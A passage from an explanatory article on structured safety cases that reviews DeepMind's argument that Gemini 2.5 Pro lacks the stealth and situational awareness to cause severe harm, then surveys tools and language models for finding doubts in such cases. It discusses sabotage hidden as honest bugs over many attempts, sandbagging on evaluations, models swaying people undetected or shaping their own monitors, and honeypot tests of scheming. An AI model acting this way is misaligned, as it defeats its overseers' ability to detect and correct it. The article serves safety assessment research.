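The accidents are still relevant, because the people and software that check an update mostly check its contents, not the intention behind it. If they approve a harmful change that an engineer made by mistake, they would probably approve the same change from a saboteur. The saboteur would need the technical skill to know which change would do the damage, but little stealth beyond making it look like ordinary work.

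How much this matters depends on the number of attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's controls stop 999 of every 1,000 changes that would be catastrophic. The one that gets through makes the news, and the other 999 do not. A human saboteur with a single attempt would have a 0.1% chance of success. A model that writes code for thousands of employees might make 1,000 attempts, and if each one that people caught looked like an honest bug, its chance of succeeding at least once would be:

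1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

DeepMind had itself listed a doubt of this kind, that AI agents may have more opportunities to cause harm than humans and so need less stealth.

The CrowdStrike outage therefore rebuts the premise as DeepMind worded it. It also counts against the broad top claim, if DeepMind meant that claim to cover harm without scheming. The accidents are only an undercutting defeater for the narrower claim that *deliberate* severe harm requires exceptional stealth.

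The French bank Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only in passing, may be a better counterexample. In 2008, it lost €4.9 billion closing positions that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up without authorisation and concealed with fictitious trades. Kerviel acted deliberately and covertly, though apparently to make a profit and not to damage the bank. The reviewers say this incident did not involve top-level covert skill either. DeepMind could answer that Kerviel had previously worked in the part of the bank that processed trades and knew its controls unusually well. To settle that disagreement, they would need a definition of "top human-level stealth", which the safety case does not provide.

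DeepMind could repair this branch by replacing the general premise with one about the oversight the model would actually face, and testing that oversight. For instance, it could plant harmful changes among ordinary ones and count how many its staff and monitors catch. If they caught 300 out of 300, DeepMind could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 1 in 100 such changes. That would be reassuring about a single attempt, but a model that could make hundreds of attempts might still get a harmful change through.

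The premise about situational awareness has a similar problem. The research DeepMind cites supports the idea that a model needs some awareness to scheme, but not that a "basic" level is the right threshold. The deployment may also give the model information it lacks, for instance if the model's instructions describe the company's network or someone leaves a password in a file.

For this reason, the reviewers object to the OR in the second branch. If a model with only one of the two abilities could still cause severe harm, DeepMind would have to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks both. That is harder to show, and it would still not cover a disaster like CrowdStrike's, which required neither ability.

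### Twenty doubts, half of them DeepMind's own

The reviewers list 20 defeaters and say DeepMind had already noted 10 of them. The table gives the main defeaters not covered in the discussion of scope.

| Doubt | Noted by DeepMind? | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A model may act too fast for human overseers | Yes | Lower the stealth threshold, or strengthen the claim about oversight |
| People may oversee AI less closely than they oversee employees, especially if it produces large amounts of code | Yes | Argue that oversight will be at least as strong |
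| The developer may have economic reasons to weaken oversight | Yes | Limit the claim to a setting with stated oversight |
| Nobody has shown how well the human reviewers and monitors work in practice | No | Provide evidence from realistic adversarial conditions |
| The tests may be too hard or too specific to predict real sabotage | Yes | Add tests, or argue that the results carry over |
| The model may have done worse than it could, deliberately or because the testers failed to bring out its best | Yes | None given |
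| The awareness tests miss what a model could learn over several sessions | No | Test models with memory and over repeated sessions |

Phuong and colleagues consider their own doubts important but expect the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers take this to mean that DeepMind accepts them as residual doubts. Assurance 2.0 requires reasons for accepting residual doubts, but DeepMind neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

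The team also found many departures from the method's rules, such as missing side claims and evidence attached directly to claims. Some are matters of format, which is unsurprising because the case was not written using Assurance 2.0. Others matter more. For example, without a side claim about why the test tasks represent real sabotage, a reader cannot tell what poor results on those tasks imply about the model in actual use.

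### Weighing the test results

Two reviewers tried to judge the strength of the test results with confirmation measures, which compare how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true and if it were false. They concluded that the tests moderately support the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top-level stealth or situational awareness on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the claims the safety case needs, which are about the model's abilities in deployment.

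One reason is that the awareness tests overlap. Nine of the eleven are variations on the same task, and the reviewers estimate that there are only about three distinct tests. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model fails nine tests, and each failure is twice as likely if the model lacks awareness as if it has it. If the tests are independent, the combined ratio is:

2⁹ = 512

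If all nine in effect repeat one test, the ratio is only 2. A reader who sees nine failures could greatly overestimate the evidence.

A model might also fail because it is bad at using tools or gives up too early, and such a failure is weak evidence about its awareness. The reviewers found only two of the five stealth tests particularly informative.

Barrett and colleagues did not publish numerical scores because they considered the necessary probabilities too subjective and most of the disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing. Even their own judgements varied between appendices, with two of the stealth tests counting weakly against DeepMind's claim in one and being close to uninformative in another.

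The two reviewers found the exercise valuable because it forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but the outputs "were not directly useful". The team recommends trying it if time permits. Although this was a single trial by two people, the result is notable because Bloomfield and Rushby recommend confirmation measures for weighing evidence, and Bloomfield co-wrote the review.

### The three counter-cases

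Each counter-case is a challenge to something DeepMind relies on to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm, not an argument that the model will cause it.

The first concerns the tests. Besides their narrowness, the reviewers point to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model aware enough to recognise a test and stealthy enough to hide its abilities might fail the tests meant to detect them. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but gave no argument for ruling it out. The reviewers object that there is no "proof" that sandbagging did not occur, which seems to ask for more than Assurance 2.0 does, since an indefeasible case does not require certainty. But the doubt is credible, and DeepMind would have to answer it, perhaps by examining the model's internal workings or trying harder to draw out hidden abilities. The counter-case also includes the objection,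 familiar from the vehicle cases, that testing a black box cannot establish the very low failure rates that severe harms call for.

The second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind compares the model with an employee, but many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once and produce more work than people can check. People also tend to trust automated systems too much and tire of alerts. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's own tests showed that models could sway people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. The model may also help write the software that monitors it, in which case the oversight is no longer independent of the model.

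In the third, the reviewers argue that product tests are never enough by themselves. DeepMind would also need to show that it uses the same version it tested, that nobody, including the model, has tampered with the testing software, and that someone has the authority to stop a deployment. The published parts of Wayve's safety case have the opposite gap, because they include process evidence but no driving results.

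### Research exercise or basis for a decision?

The review does not include a reply from DeepMind, which does not appear to have responded publicly. DeepMind could reply that the reviewers used the wrong standard. The reviewers judged the case as support for a decision to deploy the model, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it that way or published it as exploratory research.

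DeepMind's later documents offer evidence both for and against the reviewers' stricter standard. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), DeepMind repeats the argument that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, but calls the approach exploratory and attaches no explicit criteria for accepting risk to it. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. When outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, DeepMind judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind was therefore using the inability argument to help support a safety judgement about a model in public use, and the stricter standard seems fair for that purpose.

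Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework changed the role of stealth and awareness, which now mark a level at which a model might cause significant but not severe harm. The stealth required for that level is only the ability to get around basic oversight. A model that reaches it will receive periodic risk assessments, but the framework requires a full safety case only at higher levels, which concern the automation or acceleration of AI research. The lower stealth threshold is consistent with the reviewers' criticism, although DeepMind published the framework before the review.

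DeepMind has also begun to study whether its models tend to scheme, a question the reviewers raised on first reading but did not pursue. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models opportunities to scheme during coding tasks in Google's own research software. The models did not scheme unprompted in a real internal setting, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when their instructions encouraged them to act independently or gave them a hidden goal. Such results could support a separate argument that a model is unlikely to attempt harm. That argument would still be useful if a later model had both of the abilities that Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposed to lack.

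## The effort the method takes and the tools meant to reduce it

DeepMind's safety case has only two main branches, yet the outside review took about four person-months. Writing a full Assurance 2.0 case for a car would probably take far longer, which may be one reason people have used the method so little on learned systems.

In September 2026, the Assurance 2.0 web page by Bloomfield and Rushby listed one application, the DeepMind review. That list is incomplete:

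| System | Learned component? | What the team published |
|---|---|---|
| TIGARS golf cart | Yes | Outline of a case |
| Dstl's drone and driverless vehicle | Yes | Templates |
| Wayve's AV2.0 | Yes | Three fragments |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Review of a case written without the method |
| Language model that might help cyberattackers | Yes | Fragment with seven components |
| ArduCopter drone software | None described | Case for the flight-critical software |
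| HARDENS reactor protection system | None described | Case study |

The cyberattack fragment comes from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which adapts an existing template to study how much confidence such an argument can support. HARDENS has the closest link to a regulator. Bloomfield (2024), in *Assuring Transformative Technologies*, describes it as part of a project to help the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission review digital safety systems more efficiently. He did not set out to judge whether HARDENS would be acceptable in a real reactor.

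This work includes no complete safety case for a learned system and no report of a regulator accepting one. Companies seldom publish their safety cases, so a confidential one may exist.

### What grows as a case grows

Each time a team splits a claim, it adds several subclaims, a side claim and a written justification. Suppose the invented shuttle's team splits its top claim into three, splits each part into three again, and continues for four levels. With *b* parts per split and *d* levels:

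claims at the bottom = *b*ᵈ = 81

side claims = (*b*ᵈ − 1) / (*b* − 1) = 40

Another 40 claims sit above the bottom level, so the case has 161 claims before anyone records a doubt.

Each doubt may then need a small case of its own. *CLARISSA*, an October 2023 paper by Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, illustrates this with an electric light. The argument starts with five claims, which are that the light is OK, that its bulb, switch and wiring are each OK, and a side claim that these cover every case. A reviewer objects that some cases are missing, since the bulb, switch or wiring might work now but fail soon. The team answers for the bulb by citing a label that promises 10,000 hours. The objection, its three possibilities and the answer add five more statements, and the team still has to answer for the switch and the wiring.

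If the shuttle's team recorded one doubt about each of its 40 argument steps and 81 bottom claims, and each doubt took five statements to settle, the case would grow from 161 statements to 766. Many doubts would need fewer statements, but real cases do get large. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, used a case for an adaptive cruise control system with 317 nodes and one for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system with 506. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, mention that an air traffic control case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

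A larger case also needs stronger support for each part. The study of the cyberattack fragment found that 95% confidence in the top claim required 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

By the same calculation, the 150 subcases in Wayve's framework would each need about 99.97%. The calculation assumes the components are independent and the claim depends on all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend it for general use, so the figures are more useful as a warning about large cases than as a target.

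*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also proposes a way to decide which doubts to investigate first. A team would consider how much each doubt could reduce confidence, whether it threatens the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. This helps a team short of time find serious problems early, but the team still has to deal with every credible doubt for the case to be indefeasible.

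Changes to the system create more work. If 20 of the shuttle's 81 bottom claims depend on tests of its detector, the team has to revisit all 20, and any doubts the old results settled, whenever it retrains the detector. Monthly retraining would mean reviewing 240 claims a year.

### What the Clarissa tools do

Clarissa is a set of tools for building and assessing Assurance 2.0 cases. Honeywell, Adelard, SRI International and the University of Texas at Dallas developed it with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. It extends ASCE, Adelard's commercial software for creating and managing safety cases.

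The simplest checks are structural: the software reports claims without arguments, missing side claims, missing evidence and unresolved defeaters. It also carries confidence values up from the evidence and colours the claims green, amber or red. Several small doubts can together turn a parent claim amber even when everything below it is green.

Clarissa handles defeaters by marking each claim as true, false or unsupported. When someone attaches a doubt, the software works out which claims higher up lose their support. The team can refute the doubt by attaching a second defeater to it, as with the light bulb's label, and the original claim then regains its support. Tracking these changes by hand in a case with hundreds of nodes would be slow and error-prone.

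Clarissa can also build part of a case from a theory. For example, the general claim of one theory about static analysis is that a given tool shows that given code has a given property. An engineer fills in the tool, the code and the property, and Clarissa creates the subcase, with places for the required evidence and a list of known doubts. A separate synthesis assistant can draft larger structures from five inputs: a formally written top claim, a description of the system, theories, possible defeaters and the available evidence. This saves writing, but the engineers still have to produce the evidence and answer the doubts.

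The example in the 2023 paper is ArduCopter, open-source autopilot software for a drone that carries out surveillance inside a geofence. Other researchers had already built and formally verified the safety-critical part, and Varadarajan and colleagues describe no learned component in it. Three branches supported the top claim that the software is fit for purpose: the intended behaviour was right, the software implemented it correctly, and the software had no unacceptable effects. The case used four theories, and most of its recorded defeaters concerned weak justifications or missing evidence. Varadarajan and colleagues call the case large but don't say how many claims or nodes it has.

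ArduCopter is a favourable test because engineers know what static analysis can establish about ordinary code, so they can write a theory once and use it many times. Similarly, Bloomfield could explain the core of the HARDENS case with ten generic theories. A learned pedestrian detector has no comparable theory. Dstl's sensor template comes closest, but each team must still justify the hardest step, combining evidence from trials with evidence about development.

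Clarissa can also check a case's logic. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers label each claim with an object, a property and an environment, and ASCE turns the case into a logic program. Another program then checks whether the top claim follows and whether any claims contradict each other, such as claims that a system is both safe and hazardous. People have to write the rules about which properties conflict. A language model can help with the labelling, and in 2024 Bloomfield put its accuracy at about 96%. At that rate, it would mislabel about six of the shuttle's 161 claims. A false claim about pedestrians could still pass every check if it was consistent with the rest of the case.

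Some of the rework after a change can be automatic too. Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues demonstrated this in *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* by changing a program to use a software library with a known security flaw. The tools detected the change, repeated the static analysis, found that a required property no longer held and attached a new defeater to the affected claim. The tools could also repeat a detector's tests after it was retrained, but they would raise a defeater only if a test failed. If no test included wheelchair users, the tools would not reveal that the new detector missed them.

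The developers expect the tools to save a lot of effort, and Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate cases. None of these publications measures how much time the tools save.

### Catalogues of doubts

A team could also save effort by starting from doubts that others have already recorded. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched 20 years of literature but found few public cases that included defeaters. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on small drones, and sorted the defeaters into seven categories:

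| Category | Example from a drone's safety case |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The drone receives a signal on the ground, so it will receive one in the air |
| Context | Strong wind drains the battery faster than expected |
| Validity of evidence | The training data for a wind model left out the wind around tall buildings |
| Requirements | The interference detector is not sensitive enough |
| Structure | The transmitter has no backup |
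| Adversaries | Someone jams the communications |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence prevents the drone from avoiding an obstacle |

The taxonomy has a subcategory for learned components under the validity of evidence, next to one for data that drift over time. Gohar and colleagues tried it on their own case for a system that authorises drone flights, and left studies with other users to future work. They drew the taxonomy from six arguments, which is few for a general list, and tested it on the kind of system they knew best.

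The categories also mix doubts about an argument with things that can go wrong with a drone. Another of their examples, a battery that comes loose in flight, is a hazard. The corresponding doubt would be that the hazard analysis overlooked loose batteries. Rohlinger and colleagues cite Graydon (2025) for a similar criticism, that a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. A team that used the taxonomy as its hazard analysis could easily miss hazards specific to its vehicle.

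*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, June 2026) proposed a standard form for recording a single doubt. Its 16 criteria, drawn from 46 papers, include recording who raised the doubt and what risk remains after the response. The form has 23 fields, plus space for notes. Cards for the 121 doubts in the shuttle illustration would have nearly 2,800 fields, although software could fill in some.

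One of the two worked examples concerns a drone that combines radar, cameras and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. Its safety argument relied on the assumption that several sensors would make detection more reliable, but according to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their shared errors. A short note such as "sensor fusion may fail" would not have revealed that assumption.

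The same card shows that a completed form can contain weak reasoning. It lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as breaches of a two-second limit, with no explanation. The listed causes include a partly blocked view and radar clutter, but the main remedy only keeps the camera from pointing near the sun. A reviewer can at least find these problems quickly, because the cause, effect and remedy are next to each other.

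The other worked card is about a molecular program, in which strands of DNA carry out logical operations. The team has published 12 more cards from seven systems. It has not yet done a user study, so nobody knows whether the cards save time or help reviewers find more doubts.

### Do catalogued doubts transfer?

Neither publication tests whether doubts about one learned system are useful for another. A generally worded doubt can often be reused. For example, "the training data may not represent actual use" applies equally to the drone's wind model and the shuttle's detector. But to answer it, the drone team needs wind measurements from between tall buildings, while the shuttle team needs footage of pedestrians in winter coats. A team can therefore use a catalogue to find questions, but it saves little of the work of answering them.

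Some doubts are also specific to one kind of system. The DeepMind reviewers asked whether Gemini might have failed its tests deliberately. A catalogue of doubts based on pedestrian detectors would not have included that question, so a team relying on one could have missed one of the most important objections to DeepMind's case.

Gohar and colleagues recognise that fixed categories might make reviewers less creative. Reviewers could reduce this risk by writing down their own doubts before consulting a catalogue, much as the DeepMind reviewers did before their structured work began.

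### Language models as sources of doubts

Language models can produce doubts about a specific case much faster than people can. Rohlinger and colleagues studied 171 doubts that a model had written in an earlier experiment for the cruise control and collider cases. Two experts had scored each doubt from 0 to 2 on its explanation of what was wrong, where in the case the problem lay and why it mattered, with 2 meaning that the text was specific and reasonable.

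Rohlinger and colleagues measured how well the experts agreed with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Both experts were convinced by most of the model's explanations of why the cruise control doubts mattered. One gave full marks to 55 of the 75 explanations, and the other to 50. But they gave the same mark to only 42 of them, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced 57%, so κ was slightly below zero. The highest κ for any part was 0.44.

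One doubt about the cruise control case was that nobody had analysed the inner workings of the radar and machine-learning system. It scored 2 for explaining why this mattered but 0 for showing where the problem lay, because it did not identify a claim in the case. The objection is fair, but it applies to almost any learned component and gives the team little idea of what to change.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to mark doubts automatically, using those on which the experts had agreed. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision and recall:

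F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This measures how well the program reproduces the experts' marks. The program would be useful for sorting out vague or incomplete doubts, but it does not investigate whether a specific and reasonable doubt is mistaken. Because it is trained on cases where the experts agreed, it also has the least guidance on the doubts they disagreed about, which are the ones a team would most want help with.

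### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues had four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review four whole cases, including one for the part of Baidu's driving software that predicts other road users' paths. Each model reviewed each case against four criteria, with three styles of prompt and five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews.

The models also rated the cases from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average ratings were all between 2.5 and 3.75, but they agreed little better than chance about individual cases. A measure of agreement similar to Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. A team that asked only one model could therefore have received a different verdict if it had chosen another.

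Detailed instructions made the reviews much more informative. In one good example, DeepSeek-R1 flagged a claim in a medical pump's safety case that the risk of overdose had been dealt with, because there was no evidence for it, and suggested suitable tests. The tests were the more useful contribution, since ASCE can find such gaps without a language model by reporting any claim that has nothing below it.

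All four models made things up at least sometimes. They referred to elements that were not in the case, overlooked some duplicate labels even when told to list them all, and failed to report labels that broke the naming rules. Some reviews were too general to help the developers. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to check and refine the reviews.

The study could not calculate accuracy because no public set of cases comes with an agreed list of faults. Instead, one person scored all 960 reviews for qualities such as informativeness and coherence, after agreeing on guidelines with a colleague. These scores show how readable and useful the reviews were, but not how many serious faults the models missed. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The study's cases were also small, with 24 to 76 elements, compared with 317 for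 the cruise control case.

### Saving effort without losing scrutiny

Using a language model to suggest doubts is safer than using it to dismiss them. A false doubt wastes some of a reviewer's time, but a convincing wrong answer to a real doubt may lead the team to close that doubt and deploy an unsafe vehicle.

Even suggestions take time to check. If each of the 171 doubts took half an hour, one person would need about two weeks. A reviewer under that time pressure might accept or reject doubts by how plausible they sound, and the experts' marks show how unreliable that judgement can be.

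Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out difficult defeaters or includes many easy ones to make the case look robust. A team using a language model can generate easy defeaters with almost no effort. Bloomfield advises assessors to value the coverage, significance and diversity of defeaters above their number, but judging those qualities takes the expert attention that automation was supposed to save.

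*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses language models in place of experts to estimate probabilities. The models follow a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates and then revise them after seeing one another's reasons. The procedure is easier to repeat and inspect than a meeting of human experts. But models trained on similar text may share a misconception, and repeating the procedure would then produce the same wrong number.

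Tools can most safely reduce effort on checks with definite answers, such as whether a claim has evidence or whether the evidence comes from the current version of the software. Before using a language model to help judge whether a side claim is true, a team would first need to know how the model affects its reviewers. The team could plant known flaws in a case, such as a test set with no scenes under street lights, and compare how many the reviewers find with and without the model's help. Neither experiment included such a comparison.
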